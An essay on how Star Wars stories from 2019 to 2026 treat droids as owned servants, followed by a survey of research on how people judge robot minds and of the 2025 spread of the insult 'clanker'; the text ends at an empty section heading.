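Brittany N. Williams's story "Faith in an Old Friend" does address L3-37's life inside the ship. It appeared in November 2020 in *From a Certain Point of View: The Empire Strikes Back*, an anthology that retells the 1980 film through its minor characters. In *L3-37 and the "Millennium Collective" Run the Falcon* (2020), which prints part of the story, Williams said she thought of L3-37 whenever she saw the *Falcon* and wanted to make sure that "our girl is alright".

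L3-37 is fairly well in the *Falcon*'s computer, which she shares with V5-T, a transport droid, and ED-4, a former corporate spy whose mind somebody uploaded before Lando saw the ship. The two had merged into a single mind before she arrived. She has insisted on keeping her name, made sure that they have theirs, and called the trio the Millennium Collective. This is happier than the outcome in Lafferty's novel, where L3-37 seems to dissolve into something new. But the *Falcon* had been running on droid minds all along, and it is unclear from the story whether anyone asked ED-4's permission either.

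Williams gives the dialect joke a new explanation. When C-3PO plugs in, ED-4, V5-T and L3-37 all answer him at once. ED-4 looks up his words in a dictionary, V5-T calls him rude in capital letters, and L3-37 says to tell "the flyboy" to stop being cheap and replace the broken part. C-3PO gives up and reports that the ship has a peculiar dialect. L3-37 can still talk, then, though Gardner and Birth.Movies.Death. feared she was silent. She talks to her companions and to any droid who plugs in, including R2-D2, whom she likes and who sometimes drops by for a chat, but the humans never hear her.

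RetroZap's *Podcast Stardust #228* describes L3-37 as having made a home and community on the ship. She has, but she also misses Lando and the shoulders she built for herself. According to Wookieepedia, she is annoyed with him for gambling the *Falcon* away after all she did to save him, and wishes he still owned it. In *Solo* she taunted him by calling him her "organic overlord", but now she hopes for no more than a different owner.

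Later in the story, Lando boards the *Falcon* at Cloud City and remarks that it isn't the same without L3. She changes the cockpit display to show Kessel. He is just beginning to understand when a guard tells him that Darth Vader wants to see him. She is furious that he is working with Vader, but forgives him when he helps Han's friends escape.

No later story seems to finish that conversation. Wookieepedia's account of her runs through the destruction of the second Death Star to the last battle of *The Rise of Skywalker* (2019), with Lando at the controls both times, and mentions no new body or release. In that film, C-3PO gets most of his memory back, and AL1-L3, a protocol droid whom L3-37 inspired on Kessel, joins the fleet for the battle. In the tie-in book *droidography*, a battle droid named R0-GR writes that L3-37's example made him think about rebelling against his own owners, though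 he is fond of them. He has heard a rumor that her programming survives somewhere but isn't sure whether to believe it.

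## Later stories, 2019 to 2026: has the franchise taken droids more seriously?

After *Solo*, Star Wars writers mostly stopped giving droids speeches about their rights and gave them more to grieve over. Later droids die for a child, mourn an old woman and say goodbye to their friends. Their owners also rely more on reprogramming, which changes a droid more deeply than a restraining bolt does. In four of the stories below, someone reprograms a dangerous droid so that it wants to be useful.

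| Story | Droid | Who owns or controls it | Does anyone object to that? | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Mandalorian*, first season (2019) | IG-11 | Kuiil, a farmer who rebuilds him | No; the hero objects only to trusting him | Mostly sad |
| *The Rise of Skywalker* (2019) | C-3PO | Leia, who leads the Resistance | No | Sad, then comic |
| *Andor*, first season (2022) | B2EMO | The Andor family | No | Sad |
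| *The Mandalorian*, "Guns for Hire" (2023) | Former battle droids | A planet's rulers | No; the droids ask to stay | Mostly comic |
| *Dark Droids* comics (2023) | Droids across the galaxy | Their owners, then a hostile artificial mind | Yes, the villain | Horror |
| *Star Wars Outlaws* (2024) | ND-5 | Jaylen Vrax, a criminal | Yes, the heroine | Serious, with dry jokes |
| *Andor*, second season (2025) | K-2SO | The Empire, then the rebels | No | Frightening, then comic |

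### A nurse who says he was never alive

When the television series *The Mandalorian* begins, IG-11 is an assassin droid with no master. He works as a bounty hunter, as does the show's hero, a masked man named Din Djarin. They find the same target, an infant later named Grogu, and Din shoots IG-11 in the head to stop him from killing the child. Kuiil, an elderly farmer, takes the wrecked droid home, rebuilds him and patiently teaches him to walk, handle objects and serve tea.

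Kuiil has already told Din that he worked a lifetime to be free of servitude, but he never compares his past with the position of the droid he has put to work.

Din doesn't want IG-11 near the child, because droid soldiers killed his family when he was a boy. In an earlier episode, summarized in Tor.com's *The Mandalorian Makes a Detour on Tatooine in Chapter 5* (2019), he won't let a mechanic's pit droids work on his damaged ship. He then visits the cantina that turned C-3PO away in the 1977 film, where a droid now tends bar. This looks like less progress than it otherwise would because the bartender is EV-9D9, who used to torture droids for Jabba.

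Kuiil defends IG-11 by telling Din that droids are neither good nor bad but "neutral reflections of those who imprint them". Dork Side of the Force's *Are droids property, pets or people in the galaxy?* compares this to the view that people, too, are products of their environment. Kuiil's view gives Din a reason to trust IG-11, but it is a poor argument for freeing him, because a droid who only reflects whoever programmed him last has no wishes of his own for Kuiil to override. In *Last Shot*, L3-37 argues the opposite, that droids grow away from their makers.

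In the season's last episode, Din is badly hurt but refuses to take off his helmet because his creed forbids him to let any living thing see his face. IG-11 points out that he isn't a living thing, removes the helmet and treats the wound. Stormtroopers then block the group's escape. IG-11 decides to walk out and blow himself up among them, and Din tries to talk him out of it. "There is nothing to be sad about. I have never been alive," the droid tells him. Din says he isn't sad. IG-11 replies that he is a nurse droid and has analyzed Din's voice.

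The comedy is at the expense of Din, who has spent the season despising droids and now can't hide his grief for one. Critics disagree about whether IG-11 chooses to sacrifice himself. Gizmodo's *The Mandalorian’s Relationship With Droids Is Completely Messed Up* describes a droid who chooses to die for his friends. Dork Side of the Force attributes the act only to programming, because IG-11's manufacturer built him to self-destruct rather than be captured, and Kuiil built him to protect the child.

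The dialogue gives some support to both. IG-11 can't carry out the manufacturer's order until Din promises to look after Grogu, which releases IG-11 from his nursing duties. Working that out takes judgment, but it doesn't show that he has any wish he wasn't given. His remark about never having been alive settles little, because a machine could be sentient, and mind being blown up, without being alive. IG-11 says he doesn't mind, which is the excuse owners usually give, and he is the only droid in these stories who gives it for himself.

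### C-3PO takes one last look

In *The Rise of Skywalker*, which opened in American cinemas a week before that episode, C-3PO also agrees to sacrifice himself. His programming forbids him to say aloud the translation the heroes need, and the only way around the ban will erase his memory.

For once, somebody discusses the memory wipe with C-3PO first. At dinner, Owen ordered that R2-D2's memory be erased, and Bail Organa ordered the same for C-3PO while leaving the room. Rey, the heroine of the sequel trilogy, reminds C-3PO that he knows the odds better than anyone. He replies that if the mission fails, everything they have done will have been for nothing. As the technician prepares to start, Poe asks C-3PO what he is doing, and he says he is taking one last look at his friends.

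A person might well make the same sacrifice with a galaxy at stake, so C-3PO's choice is much better evidence of consent than the conversation L3-37 has with the *Falcon*. But he has spent his life obeying people who can switch him off, and nobody tells him that he may refuse. The film then goes back to playing droids for laughs. C-3PO wakes up without his memories and politely introduces himself to people he has known for years, a running joke that lasts until R2-D2 restores his backup.

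Looper's *Star Wars Needs To Address Its Biggest Droid Problem*, a 2026 complaint about the whole franchise, says that the philosopher John Locke would have called a memory wipe a kind of death. Locke held that a person lasts as long as their memory of what they did and felt. By that standard, the droid who introduces himself to Poe is a new person with the old C-3PO's manners, and R2-D2's backup brings the old C-3PO back from the dead. The film restores him in a brief comic scene, though screenwriters who took Locke's view seriously would have had to treat the restoration as a resurrection.

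### B2EMO's house

In the series *Obi-Wan Kenobi* (2022), ten-year-old Leia scolds her cousin for treating a droid badly. /Film's *The Mandalorian Goes All Blade Runner On Droid Labor* places this within a change between generations. Droids are mindless enemies in the prequels, Han is rude to them in the original trilogy, and by the sequels Poe and Rey treat BB-8 as somebody with wants of his own. The pattern is inconsistent, since Leia grows up to switch C-3PO off mid-sentence and Poe's comrades still call him BB-8's master.

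*Andor*, which began later that year, takes droids more seriously, though its characters talk about them less. It follows Cassian Andor, a thief who becomes a rebel spy, in the years before *Rogue One*. His adoptive mother, Maarva, lives on the planet Ferrix with B2EMO, an old, boxy, stammering salvage droid known as Bee. When Maarva dies, neighbors come to clear out her house, and the scene opens from Bee's point of view. He doesn't want to leave, so Brasso, a family friend, agrees to stay the night with him.

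Nothing in the scene makes fun of the droid. In Inverse's *Star Wars canon is fixing the most bigoted thing*, an article about the bigotry of the classic films, Ryan Britt noted that nobody suggests shutting Bee off or wiping his memory to spare him the pain. That restraint stands out because Owen ordered a wipe with far less cause. Britt went further and concluded that Bee is "a citizen of Ferrix", not a pet or a tool.

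Britt also suggested a cause: the people of Ferrix might have heard of L3-37's revolt on Kessel and thought about it, since *Solo* takes place about five years before *Andor*. But no one in *Andor* mentions the revolt, and the family's affection for Bee, who has evidently lived with them for a long time, is enough to explain the scene.

Calling Bee a "citizen" also goes beyond the evidence. Brasso kindly treats him like a bereaved child or an elderly relative, but no one says whether Bee could have left Maarva while she was alive, or who owns him now that she is dead. Being treated as family doesn't show that he is free, since households have often included people they owned, as the Roman *familia* included slaves.

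At Maarva's funeral, Bee projects a recording of her urging the town to fight the Empire. An Imperial officer kicks the droid over to stop it, and the crowd attacks the soldiers. The assault on Bee helps start an uprising, a reversal of the older films, in which people routinely kick, shove and silence droids.

### The droids who ask to go on serving

*The Mandalorian* returned to the subject in "Guns for Hire", an episode broadcast on April 5, 2023. Gizmodo describes Din at the start of the third season as insisting, despite his earlier change of heart, that IG-11 was the only good droid in the galaxy. Din tries to rebuild IG-11, fails, and ends up with R5-D4, whom he constantly criticizes. R5-D4 is the red astromech that Owen sent back to the Jawas in the 1977 film, so one of the droids nobody looked for in their vehicle survived, though his new owner also wanted a different droid.

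Din and his ally Bo-Katan Kryze visit Plazir-15, a planet whose citizens devote themselves to art, leisure and direct democracy. Droids do all the work. Many are old battle droids, reprogrammed instead of scrapped, and some have begun to attack people. According to Archivum's *Chapter 22*, a fan wiki's account of the plot, a switch would turn all the droids off, but the citizens voted against any interruption in service. The security chief, Helgait, says the citizens could no longer survive without the droids' service. The citizens live on the droids' labor and vote on their working hours, so the droids are evidently not citizens themselves.

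The rulers ask for help, and Din, who lost his family to machines like these, is delighted. "You had me at battle droids," he says. At the docks he kicks one cargo-carrying droid after another to see which will react. Most ignore him. One finally shoves him and runs, and Bo-Katan shoots it after a chase through the streets. A reviewer at AIPT found the fight "wonderfully absurd". Gizmodo saw a man bullying workers until one gave him an excuse to kill it. The staging is comic, but the joke works only if viewers forget for a minute or two how they felt about IG-11.

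A clue leads to the Resistor, a bar for droids. In a reversal of the cantina's ban on droids, the room falls silent when the humans walk in. Din picks up a tool and threatens to take out the bartender's memory circuit unless he cooperates. The bartender offers to help. He explains that the droids fear losing their places, that the New Republic would have scrapped many of them, and that Plazir gives them "a second chance". He adds that because human lives are so short, serving is a way for droids to repay their makers. The other droids beep in agreement.

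This is the fullest statement in Star Wars of the view that droids want to serve, and it comes from a droid. Inverse's *The Mandalorian Just Expanded on the Most Mysterious Culture in Star Wars* accepts that view. It welcomes the glimpse of droids with a social life and argues that if droids deserve rights, these include "the right to just work and be happy". Critics who would free droids regardless of what the droids want should take this point seriously, because a droid who has friends, a regular bar and work he is proud of has a lot to lose.

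But the bartender is talking to a man who has just threatened to pull out his memory. He also says the alternative to service is the scrapyard, and a right to go on working is worth less to droids who can't safely stop. The bar's drink, Nepenthé, lubricates the droids and, by his description, patches their programming whenever the city's central computer changes its commands. /Film points out that in Homer's *Odyssey* nepenthe is a drug for forgetting sorrow, and asks whether the droids enjoy the work or are merely programmed to enjoy it. No one on Plazir could find out by asking them, because the drink might have programmed their answer.

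The solution to the mystery avoids all this. Helgait has slipped microscopic droids into one batch of the drink to turn the workers violent. The droids had no grievance and planned no revolt, so both Din's suspicions and any hope that they wanted something better were unfounded. Helgait is exiled for endangering the citizens, and the droids go back to work. GamesRadar thought the episode only gently questioned the politics of a leisured society. Gizmodo called it one of the most morally repugnant hours Star Wars has produced, but doubted that the cruelty was deliberate. Gizmodo's verdict depends on seeing the droids as people, as the show's first season had encouraged viewers to do.

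The next episode gives IG-11's sacrifice a comic sequel. Mechanics have turned what is left of his body into a walking machine that Grogu rides in, pressing buttons to make it say "yes" and "no". At the end of the season Din finds a replacement memory circuit, and IG-11 wakes up as the marshal of a town, though no scene shows anyone asking whether he wants the post.

### A villain takes up the cause

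Later in 2023, Marvel's *Dark Droids* comics put droid servitude at the center of a large crossover. An artificial intelligence called the Scourge spreads from droid to droid and absorbs them into a single mind. Jennings observes that the story shows how heavily the galaxy relies on droids, and how badly that could go if they turned against it.

The Scourge draws attention to droids' subservience, but Looper objects that his politics are easy to dismiss because he is a maniacal villain. He resembles IG-88, who planned a droid uprising in a 1996 story, and the surgeon in *Last Shot* who wanted to free machines by sending them orders to kill. All three recognize a real injustice but propose something worse. A droid inside the Scourge's collective mind has less freedom than R2-D2 has with Luke, so readers can be glad that the Scourge loses without asking what kind of life the surviving droids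 return to.

### ND-5's bolt

A restraining bolt matters more to the plot of the video game *Star Wars Outlaws* (2024) than one has since R2-D2 talked Luke into removing his. The heroine, a thief named Kay Vess, works with ND-5, a grim commando droid from the Clone Wars who wears a long coat. He belongs to Jaylen Vrax, who planned the robbery she is to carry out. For much of the game they are a comic pair, with Kay being flippant and ND-5 answering literally. Digital Trends' *One small Star Wars Outlaws moment gets autism representation right* describes an initial expectation that ND-5 would be another droid whose autistic traits the writers played for laughs, but praises how the game handles one moment between him and Kay.

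Near the end of the game, Vrax betrays Kay. When she refuses his terms, he activates ND-5's restraining bolt and ND-5 knocks her out, as GameRiv's *Star Wars Outlaws* recounts. The bolt makes a droid attack his friend, whereas in the 1977 film it only makes C-3PO come when called. The scene works only if ND-5 doesn't want to hurt Kay, so the designers have to assume that a droid has a will for the bolt to override, which earlier writers left open.

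Kay later frees ND-5 and defeats Vrax. ND-5 could then go anywhere, but he chooses to stay with Kay. Sportskeeda calls him "as free as a droid could be", which unintentionally suggests that a droid's freedom may be limited. His release is an exception to the rule that heroes leave droid ownership alone, because Kay removes the device for his sake and doesn't become his next master. But her quarrel is with Vrax over what he has done to a partner she has come to trust, and she draws no conclusion about droids in general.

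After the main story, players could go on exploring with ND-5, who was free according to the plot but still wore the restraining bolt on his chest. This was presumably an oversight in the artwork, but fans complained. In Game File's *A brief Star Wars Outlaws Endgame Q&A*, the creative director, Julian Gerighty, said he had seen their requests to remove the bolt. He hadn't yet raised it with his team, "but it has to happen".

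Mike Chen's novel *Low Red Moon*, published on February 3, 2026, tells how Vrax came to own ND-5. In the early chapters Vrax, then called Jaylen Barsha, is under house arrest with his rich family. In the passage published in Read Star Wars' *Read an excerpt from Star Wars Outlaws*, he notices that the droid bringing his breakfast is wearing a jacket that is splitting at the shoulders. His mother has dressed the droids because she finds them cold. Amused, Jaylen shortens the droid's long registry number to ND-5 and asks whether he minds, and ND-5 answers, "I have no preference."

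The scene is set up as an old-fashioned droid joke, but ND-5 is there to murder the household. He kills everyone except Jaylen, who stuns him and reprograms him as a bodyguard. Jaylen therefore has an unusually good reason to want a restraining bolt on him, and the novel is interesting for what happens as that reason weakens. According to The Cosmic Circus' *‘Star Wars Outlaws’*, Jaylen keeps promising to remove the bolt and finding reasons not to, while ND-5 grows frustrated that his owner won't trust him.

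Half the chapters are told from ND-5's point of view. The Cosmic Circus thought this was a first for Star Wars books, but Looper notes that droids often narrate their thoughts in the novels, and Brittany N. Williams had already written from inside the *Falcon*. Chen's addition is a gradual change in the droid's language, which Mynock Manor's *Canon Novel Review* traces from detached precision in the account of the massacre to later narration in which ND-5 has hunches and considers other people's beliefs. The Future of the Force's *Book Review* (2026) misses this change, praising ND-5 as a cold, calculating machine who takes everything literally and "without emotion".

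Both reviews can be accurate, because somebody with feelings can have a flat voice. If Mynock Manor is right, though, *Low Red Moon* is an unusually harsh criticism of droid ownership. Jaylen is frightened, sometimes fond of ND-5 and always about to do the decent thing, yet the droid stays fitted with a restraining bolt for years.

### K-2SO changes sides

The second season of *Andor* (2025) explains how Cassian met K-2SO, his sarcastic partner in *Rogue One*. The Empire provokes a massacre in a city square on the planet Ghorman and sends in security droids, which seize protesters and hurl them aside. When one comes after Cassian, a local man rams it with a vehicle. Cassian takes the broken droid to the rebel base, where technicians repair and reprogram it. K-2SO wakes up on the rebels' side and within a few episodes is the funniest character in the show.

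Nobody objects to this, because the droid was killing people and now he saves them. But if the rebels had captured a stormtrooper, rewritten his mind and sent him out to fight his old comrades, viewers would be appalled. The contrast is sharper because Star Wars has a stormtrooper who changes sides by choice. In *The Force Awakens*, Finn deserts after refusing to fire on villagers, and that choice makes him a hero. K-2SO has no scene in which he comes to see that the massacre was wrong, because a technician makes that judgment for him and reprograms him.

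A defender of the rebels could say that K-2SO had even less choice under the Empire, which built him to obey. After the rebels reprogram him, he argues with orders and insults his friends. In *Rogue One*, Cassian attributes that bluntness to the reprogramming. If he is right, the rebels gave K-2SO more of a will than he started with, perhaps by accident. That is a fair defense of reprogramming an armed enemy, but it doesn't explain why the rebels are entitled to keep him afterward.

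The older argument about restraining bolts is harder to apply to reprogrammed droids. A bolt is at least a sign that owner and droid may disagree, but a well-reprogrammed droid, such as K-2SO or IG-11, serves willingly and shows no sign of a conflict. Jaylen uses both a bolt and reprogramming on ND-5, which suggests that he doesn't quite trust the reprogramming.

### A parallel rebellion?

Anthony Lioi, an American scholar who writes about fan culture and the environment, thinks critics have overlooked a droid rebellion alongside the human one. In *Waiting for R2D2* (2017), he asked why droids as smart as R2-D2 and C-3PO "get treated as children and property". He returned to them in *Friends Everywhere*, which the Marxist journal *Spectre* published on September 1, 2026, as a reply to another writer's article on *Andor*.

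Lioi calls droids the most prominent slave "race" in the franchise and says that the original trilogy treats them as persons only when it suits the Rebellion. He compares R2-D2, who carries the plans for the Death Star, with Bee, who carries Maarva's call to arms. Lioi thinks Bee succeeds because he is low to the ground and socially invisible, so the soldiers don't notice him. The people of Ferrix see him as one of Maarva's household, and they riot when the officer kicks him. Lioi sees this as a shift from droids as comic relief to droids as comrades on whom the movement depends.

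Lioi is right about how much the rebels owe to droids, and about how often that help depends on organics underestimating them. It is less clear that the droids are rebelling for their own sake. Bee plays a speech recorded by a woman he loved. The speech, which Lioi quotes in full, is about Ferrix, the Empire and the danger of sleeping through tyranny, and doesn't mention droids. Even if Ferrix had won its freedom that afternoon, Bee would still have been somebody's salvage droid. K-2SO, whom Lioi names beside Bee as an heir of R2-D2 and C-3PO, joined the rebels after a technician altered his programming.

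Lioi also suggests that Bee's hologram of Maarva resembles the glowing Jedi who return after death, and that *Andor* may be hinting that the Force flows through droids as well. The hologram does resemble them, but if it shows a ghost, the ghost is Maarva and not a droid. Lioi's allegorical reading works better. In it, the droids stand for the fans, who answer back although Disney expects them to consume quietly. Like the critic who in 1978 took the robots to stand for human workers, Lioi ends up saying more about people than about droids.

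### Better loved, still owned

In a complaint written a few months before *Star Wars* turns fifty, Looper accepts most of what Britt had admired. Bee, R2-D2 and Chopper, the bad-tempered astromech of the animated series *Rebels*, all have people who love and respect them and let them act for themselves, but those people still own them.

Since 2019, writers have let droids grieve and let organics grieve for them, without a joke to break the mood. They also treat dislike of droids as a prejudice with a history. Viewers see the attack that made Din hate droids, whereas they never learn why the bartender in the 1977 film objects to C-3PO. Jod Na Nawood, the pirate in *Skeleton Crew* (2024), is also bigoted against droids, and Looper lists this as one of his main traits.

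Prejudice is a convenient subject, however, because a hero can overcome it by himself. Looper compares Din's story to *Green Book*, the 2018 film in which a white driver overcomes his prejudice after getting to know one Black passenger, and complains that it does as little for droids in general. Din learns to love IG-11, but in the third season he kicks droid dockworkers. Even without prejudice, Din could own R5-D4 with a clear conscience, just as Luke owned two droids without ever being rude to them.

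Britt's word "fixing" therefore describes how kindly the newer stories treat droids better than it describes their politics. *Andor* is his strongest evidence, but it also shows the limit of his claim. It spends two seasons on prison labor, occupation and the sacrifices of resistance, and it treats Bee with great tenderness, yet none of its rebels wonders whether a movement against tyranny should own anyone. The few exceptions are L3-37, who opposed ownership outright in 2018; the Scourge, which opposes it but is a monster; and Kay, who ends it for one friend.

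The other releases of 2026 don't change the picture much. The plot of *The Mandalorian and Grogu* centers on rescuing Rotta, the son of Jabba the Hutt, from what The A.V. Club calls a sort of indentured servitude as an arena fighter. Eight years earlier, L3-37 had failed to get anyone interested in droids fighting in a cage. The manga *Star Wars Visions: Tsukumo* pits a surviving Jedi against an Imperial droid. The droid has a serious speaking part, but uses it to make a long case against the Jedi order, not to discuss the treatment of droids. Colbert (2026), in *‘Star Wars Visions: Tsukumo’*, describes the droid as a mouthpiece for the fans, airing everything wrong with the Jedi.

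Looper calls for a story in which droids gain real autonomy, and argues that the premise of their servitude matters little to the plots. *Outlaws* is a good counterexample to the second claim, because its climax depends on the bolt. Looper's suggestions are modest: a colony of independent droids, a mechanic who repairs discarded models and helps to free them, or a motion for droid rights in the Senate. The 2004 game *Knights of the Old Republic II* was going to include a planet of droids, but the developers cut it. *The Mask of Fear*, Alexander Freed's 2025 novel about politicians in the early days of the Empire, mentions droid rights, but no senator has yet proposed them on screen.

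## Droids in arguments about real robots and AI, 2013 to 2026

In June 2013, soon after Erik Sofge complained in *Slate* that George Lucas didn't care about metal people, the American law professor Ilya Somin asked why audiences, himself included, hadn't cared either. Somin considered droids clearly intelligent and sentient, able to feel fear and pain, yet he had hardly considered their oppression until he read Sofge. He thought people presume droids can't really have human rights because they look artificial.

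Somin compared the droids with the house-elves in Harry Potter, who he thought win more sympathy because they look more like people. When science fiction argues for the rights of artificial beings, he wrote, it usually makes them look human. His examples were Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, and R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot detective in Isaac Asimov's novels. Somin called the audience's attitude "moral blindness". He wrote that it did no serious harm in 2013, because nobody had built a robot comparable to C-3PO or R2-D2, but that it could become a serious problem if AI developed far enough.

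Looks can't be the whole explanation. The elves also have Hermione to argue for them, and in 2013 no droid in the films had an advocate. People also love R2-D2 despite his barrel-shaped body. Hsu's *Star Wars Droids Top Sci-Fi Robots Survey* reports that he and C-3PO came top when the company Conversica asked Americans about their favorite science fiction robots. Somin's point works better for rights than for affection, since many people love R2-D2 and have never wondered who owns him.

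Jim Davies, the cognitive scientist who wrote about the battle droids' fixed faces in *Nautilus*, thought a droid's looks let viewers choose how much to care. The droids in the films look too strange to pass for living creatures, so viewers can keep their distance when they want to and still grow fond of R2-D2. But when a monster tears the humanlike android Bishop in half in the *Alien* series, Davies wrote, viewers react as if they were watching a murder.

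Davies saw a similar split in how people treat real machines. Experiments had found that people respond to a spell-checker much as they would to a person, and some owners grow attached to their robotic vacuum cleaners. People can evidently grow fond of a machine that has no face or story, so their affection is a poor guide to whether the machine can suffer.

Alan Jern, a psychologist, was more willing to trust such reactions. In the 2021 Nautilus essay in which he welcomed L3-37's outburst about sentience, he argued that people will judge the minds of future robots much as they already judge those of droids. He drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by assuming that it acts sensibly to get what it wants. Hunger explains why a friend walks toward the fridge, but not why a drone flies toward it. Jern wrote that the better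 this kind of explanation works, the more readily people attribute sentience.

R2-D2 does very well by this standard. He deceives Luke over the restraining bolt, and children generally can't deceive people that way until they are at least three or four. Jern also cited a 2007 survey of more than 2,000 people, which found that people judge a mind by its ability to plan and decide and by its ability to feel. Only humans scored high on both.

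Jern noticed that filmmakers can manipulate viewers' judgments about droids' minds. K-2SO slouches and waves his arms, while Imperial droids of the same model move stiffly and precisely. Viewers sense more of a mind in K-2SO, though Jern granted that a stiff droid might be just as sentient. Companies can give real products an appealing manner too. Jibo, a home robot that turned to look at people and told jokes, won over many families, and some planned funerals when they heard that its servers would shut down.

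Jern concluded that since audiences have happily granted minds to droids for decades, they should be prepared to grant that real AIs might have them. That is reasonable as a plea for open-mindedness, but the films provide little practice in judging whether a real machine has feelings. Viewers can safely believe that BB-8 is sad because his writers decide what he feels, but they could be wrong about a real machine, whose feelings no writer can settle.

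### What studies have measured

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether audiences credit R2-D2 or C-3PO with minds or moral standing. The closest study, *Optimus Primed* (Banks, 2020), surveyed 410 people roughly representative of the American population. They explained what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works, then named as many fictional robots as they could remember. R2-D2 and C-3PO were among the most common answers for film and television, along with the Terminator, WALL-E and the Transformers. Participants rated how good each character was and how much sympathy they felt for it. Finally, they watched a video of a real humanoid robot called Ray and rated its mind, its trustworthiness and their willingness to work with it.

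The number of robots people remembered was unrelated to what they thought of Ray, but people who felt more warmly toward the fictional robots were somewhat more likely to see feelings in Ray, trust it and agree to work with it. The link was weak, with the two sets of ratings sharing about 7 percent of their variation. It also doesn't show that films made anyone kinder to robots, because softhearted people may feel sorry for both real and fictional ones. Participants generally saw little feeling in Ray, rating it 2.4 out of 7 on average.

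Another of Banks' results recalls Lucas's claim that droids only act human because somebody programmed them to. About 72 percent of the participants mentioned programming or design when they described robots. Those who did tended to see less feeling in Ray, but were more inclined to think it could handle its surroundings on its own. Owen treats R2-D2 in roughly the same way, as capable but unfeeling.

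In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 real AI systems and 12 other things, including animals and a rock, on what they could do and feel and on whether they could be treated rightly or wrongly. On that last question, every AI system scored above the rock and below the ant. The highest-scoring AI was Jennie, a robot puppy, and the lowest was a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Jennie's score suggests that Somin put the point too narrowly, because a machine can gain moral standing in people's eyes by looking like a dog. The study included no droids, so it doesn't show where people would place R2-D2. They would probably place him well above the ant, but they would be rating a film character whose whimpers they had heard.

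### "Clanker"

Far more people have met the comparison between droids and real machines through an insult. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2025) defines "clanker" as a derogatory word for a robot, a chatbot or anything else that uses AI. The word predates Star Wars, though news reports that summer usually traced it there. The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *clanker* entry dates from 1958, when the writer William Tenn used the word for robots in films. In Frederik Pohl's novel *Gateway*, published in 1977, the same year as the first Star Wars film, a patient loses his temper with his computerized therapist and calls it a "crazy old clanker", which is very close to how people use the word now.

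Star Wars adopted the word "clanker" in 2005 with *Republic Commando*, a video game about an elite squad of clone soldiers. Prospect's *Is it okay to say clanker?* (2025) recounts how one of them ends a battle by shouting "Back to the scrap heap, clankers!" *The Clone Wars* made the word common from October 2008. According to Gizmodo's *The ‘Star Wars’ Slur That Has Been Mainstreamed by Anti-AI Discourse*, Obi-Wan later explains in the series that the name comes from the noise battle droids make, and other stories extended it to droids of every kind.

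The change matters because the clones, themselves made-to-order soldiers, use "clanker" to insult an army that is trying to kill them. In the first lines the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes from the series, they are retreating because there are too many "clankers" to fight. Calling a protocol droid or an astromech a "clanker" insults somebody's servant.

Fans turned "clanker" into a joke about racism years before most people had heard it. Know Your Meme's *What's With All The 'Clanker' Memes On TikTok?* dates its popularity on r/PrequelMemes, a Reddit forum for jokes about the prequels, to 2018 and 2019. The linguist Adam Aleksic told Rolling Stone India's *How ‘Clanker’ Became the Internet’s New Favorite Slur* (2025) that the forum's users treated it as a clear analogy to the n-word. For example, they posted pictures of droids giving people permission to say it.

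In NPR's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025), Aleksic recalled that people on Twitter were saying in January 2025 that they needed a slur for AI. "Clanker" took off at the end of June, when a video of someone shouting it at a delivery robot spread on TikTok. In a similar video from July, a man and a woman drive past a delivery robot stopped on the grass and yell at it to get off the streets. People soon applied the insult to chatbots, image generators and automated phone lines. In late July, Ruben Gallego, a US senator from Arizona, promoted a bill on customer service by promising that "you don't have to talk to a clanker if you don't want to." By the end of August, posts about clankers had hundreds of millions of views, according to a New York Times article that Cambridge Dictionary quotes.

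The word has stayed in use longer than most summer jokes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a November study of online conflict over AI, lists it among the terms that have spread as opinion has polarized. By then people could use it without having seen a battle droid. For example, Gallego's post doesn't mention Star Wars, and there is no sign that the films influenced his bill.

### The argument over the skits

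Many of the videos are short comedies about a future in which people discriminate against robots. In one, which had more than 7.7 million views by early August 2025, a young Black man plays a father in 2044 whose daughter has brought home a robot boyfriend. He questions the robot about its intentions while coughing "clanker" into his fist. Rolling Stone India compares such skits to *Guess Who's Coming to Dinner*, the 1967 film about a white woman who introduces her Black fiancé to her parents. Harker Aquila's *“Clanker” stems from growing fatigue with AI technology* describes another skit, in which the comedian Stanzi Potenza plays a waitress with a Southern accent who belittles a robot customer in a 1950s-style restaurant. Student Life's *Clanker* (2025) describes a third, in which a policeman pulls over a robot driver and abuses it, and condemns the joke as disguised racism.

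That August, someone on X posted a drawing, supposedly by their son, of a Star Wars battle droid hugging its knees, surrounded by insults such as "tin skin", "oil slurper" and "clanker". Salon's *Is “clanker” a slur?* (2025) reports that the picture set off a debate about whether the fashion for robot insults was thinly veiled racism. One user called the meme an excuse for white people "to almost say slurs with plausible deniability".

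The critics were mostly worried about Black people, whose treatment under segregation gives the restaurant skit its setting and its jokes. Few of them were complaining that the jokes hurt chatbots, so the reply that a chatbot has no feelings may be true but doesn't address most of the criticism. Tanel Mütt distinguishes these two concerns in a master's thesis, *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives* (2026). By the usual academic definition, a slur expresses contempt for people because they belong to a social group, so "clanker" doesn't qualify. Yet many of the people he studied treated it like a slur anyway, sometimes because they had noticed that the people saying it also used real slurs.

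Mütt also suggests a more favorable interpretation, that "clanker" deflates the hype about AI by describing it as mechanical and ridiculous. This fits when someone uses the insult for an automated phone line, but it doesn't fit the skits. The joke about a father humiliating his daughter's robot boyfriend only works if it treats the robot as a person. Aleksic made this point to NPR, saying that people who say "clanker" give robots more personality than they really have.

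Nicole Holliday, a linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Rolling Stone India that slurs usually come from a powerful majority, and that people tolerate this one because they see humans as the weaker side. That explanation fits a worker cursing the software that might replace him. In the restaurant skit, though, the waitress has the power and the robot has to put up with her. The joke may well be on the waitress, just as the joke in the film could be on Lando when L3-37 asks for equal rights. But viewers who simply enjoy the insults can laugh at the robot, and view counts don't show which character people laughed at.

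### The cantina in 2026

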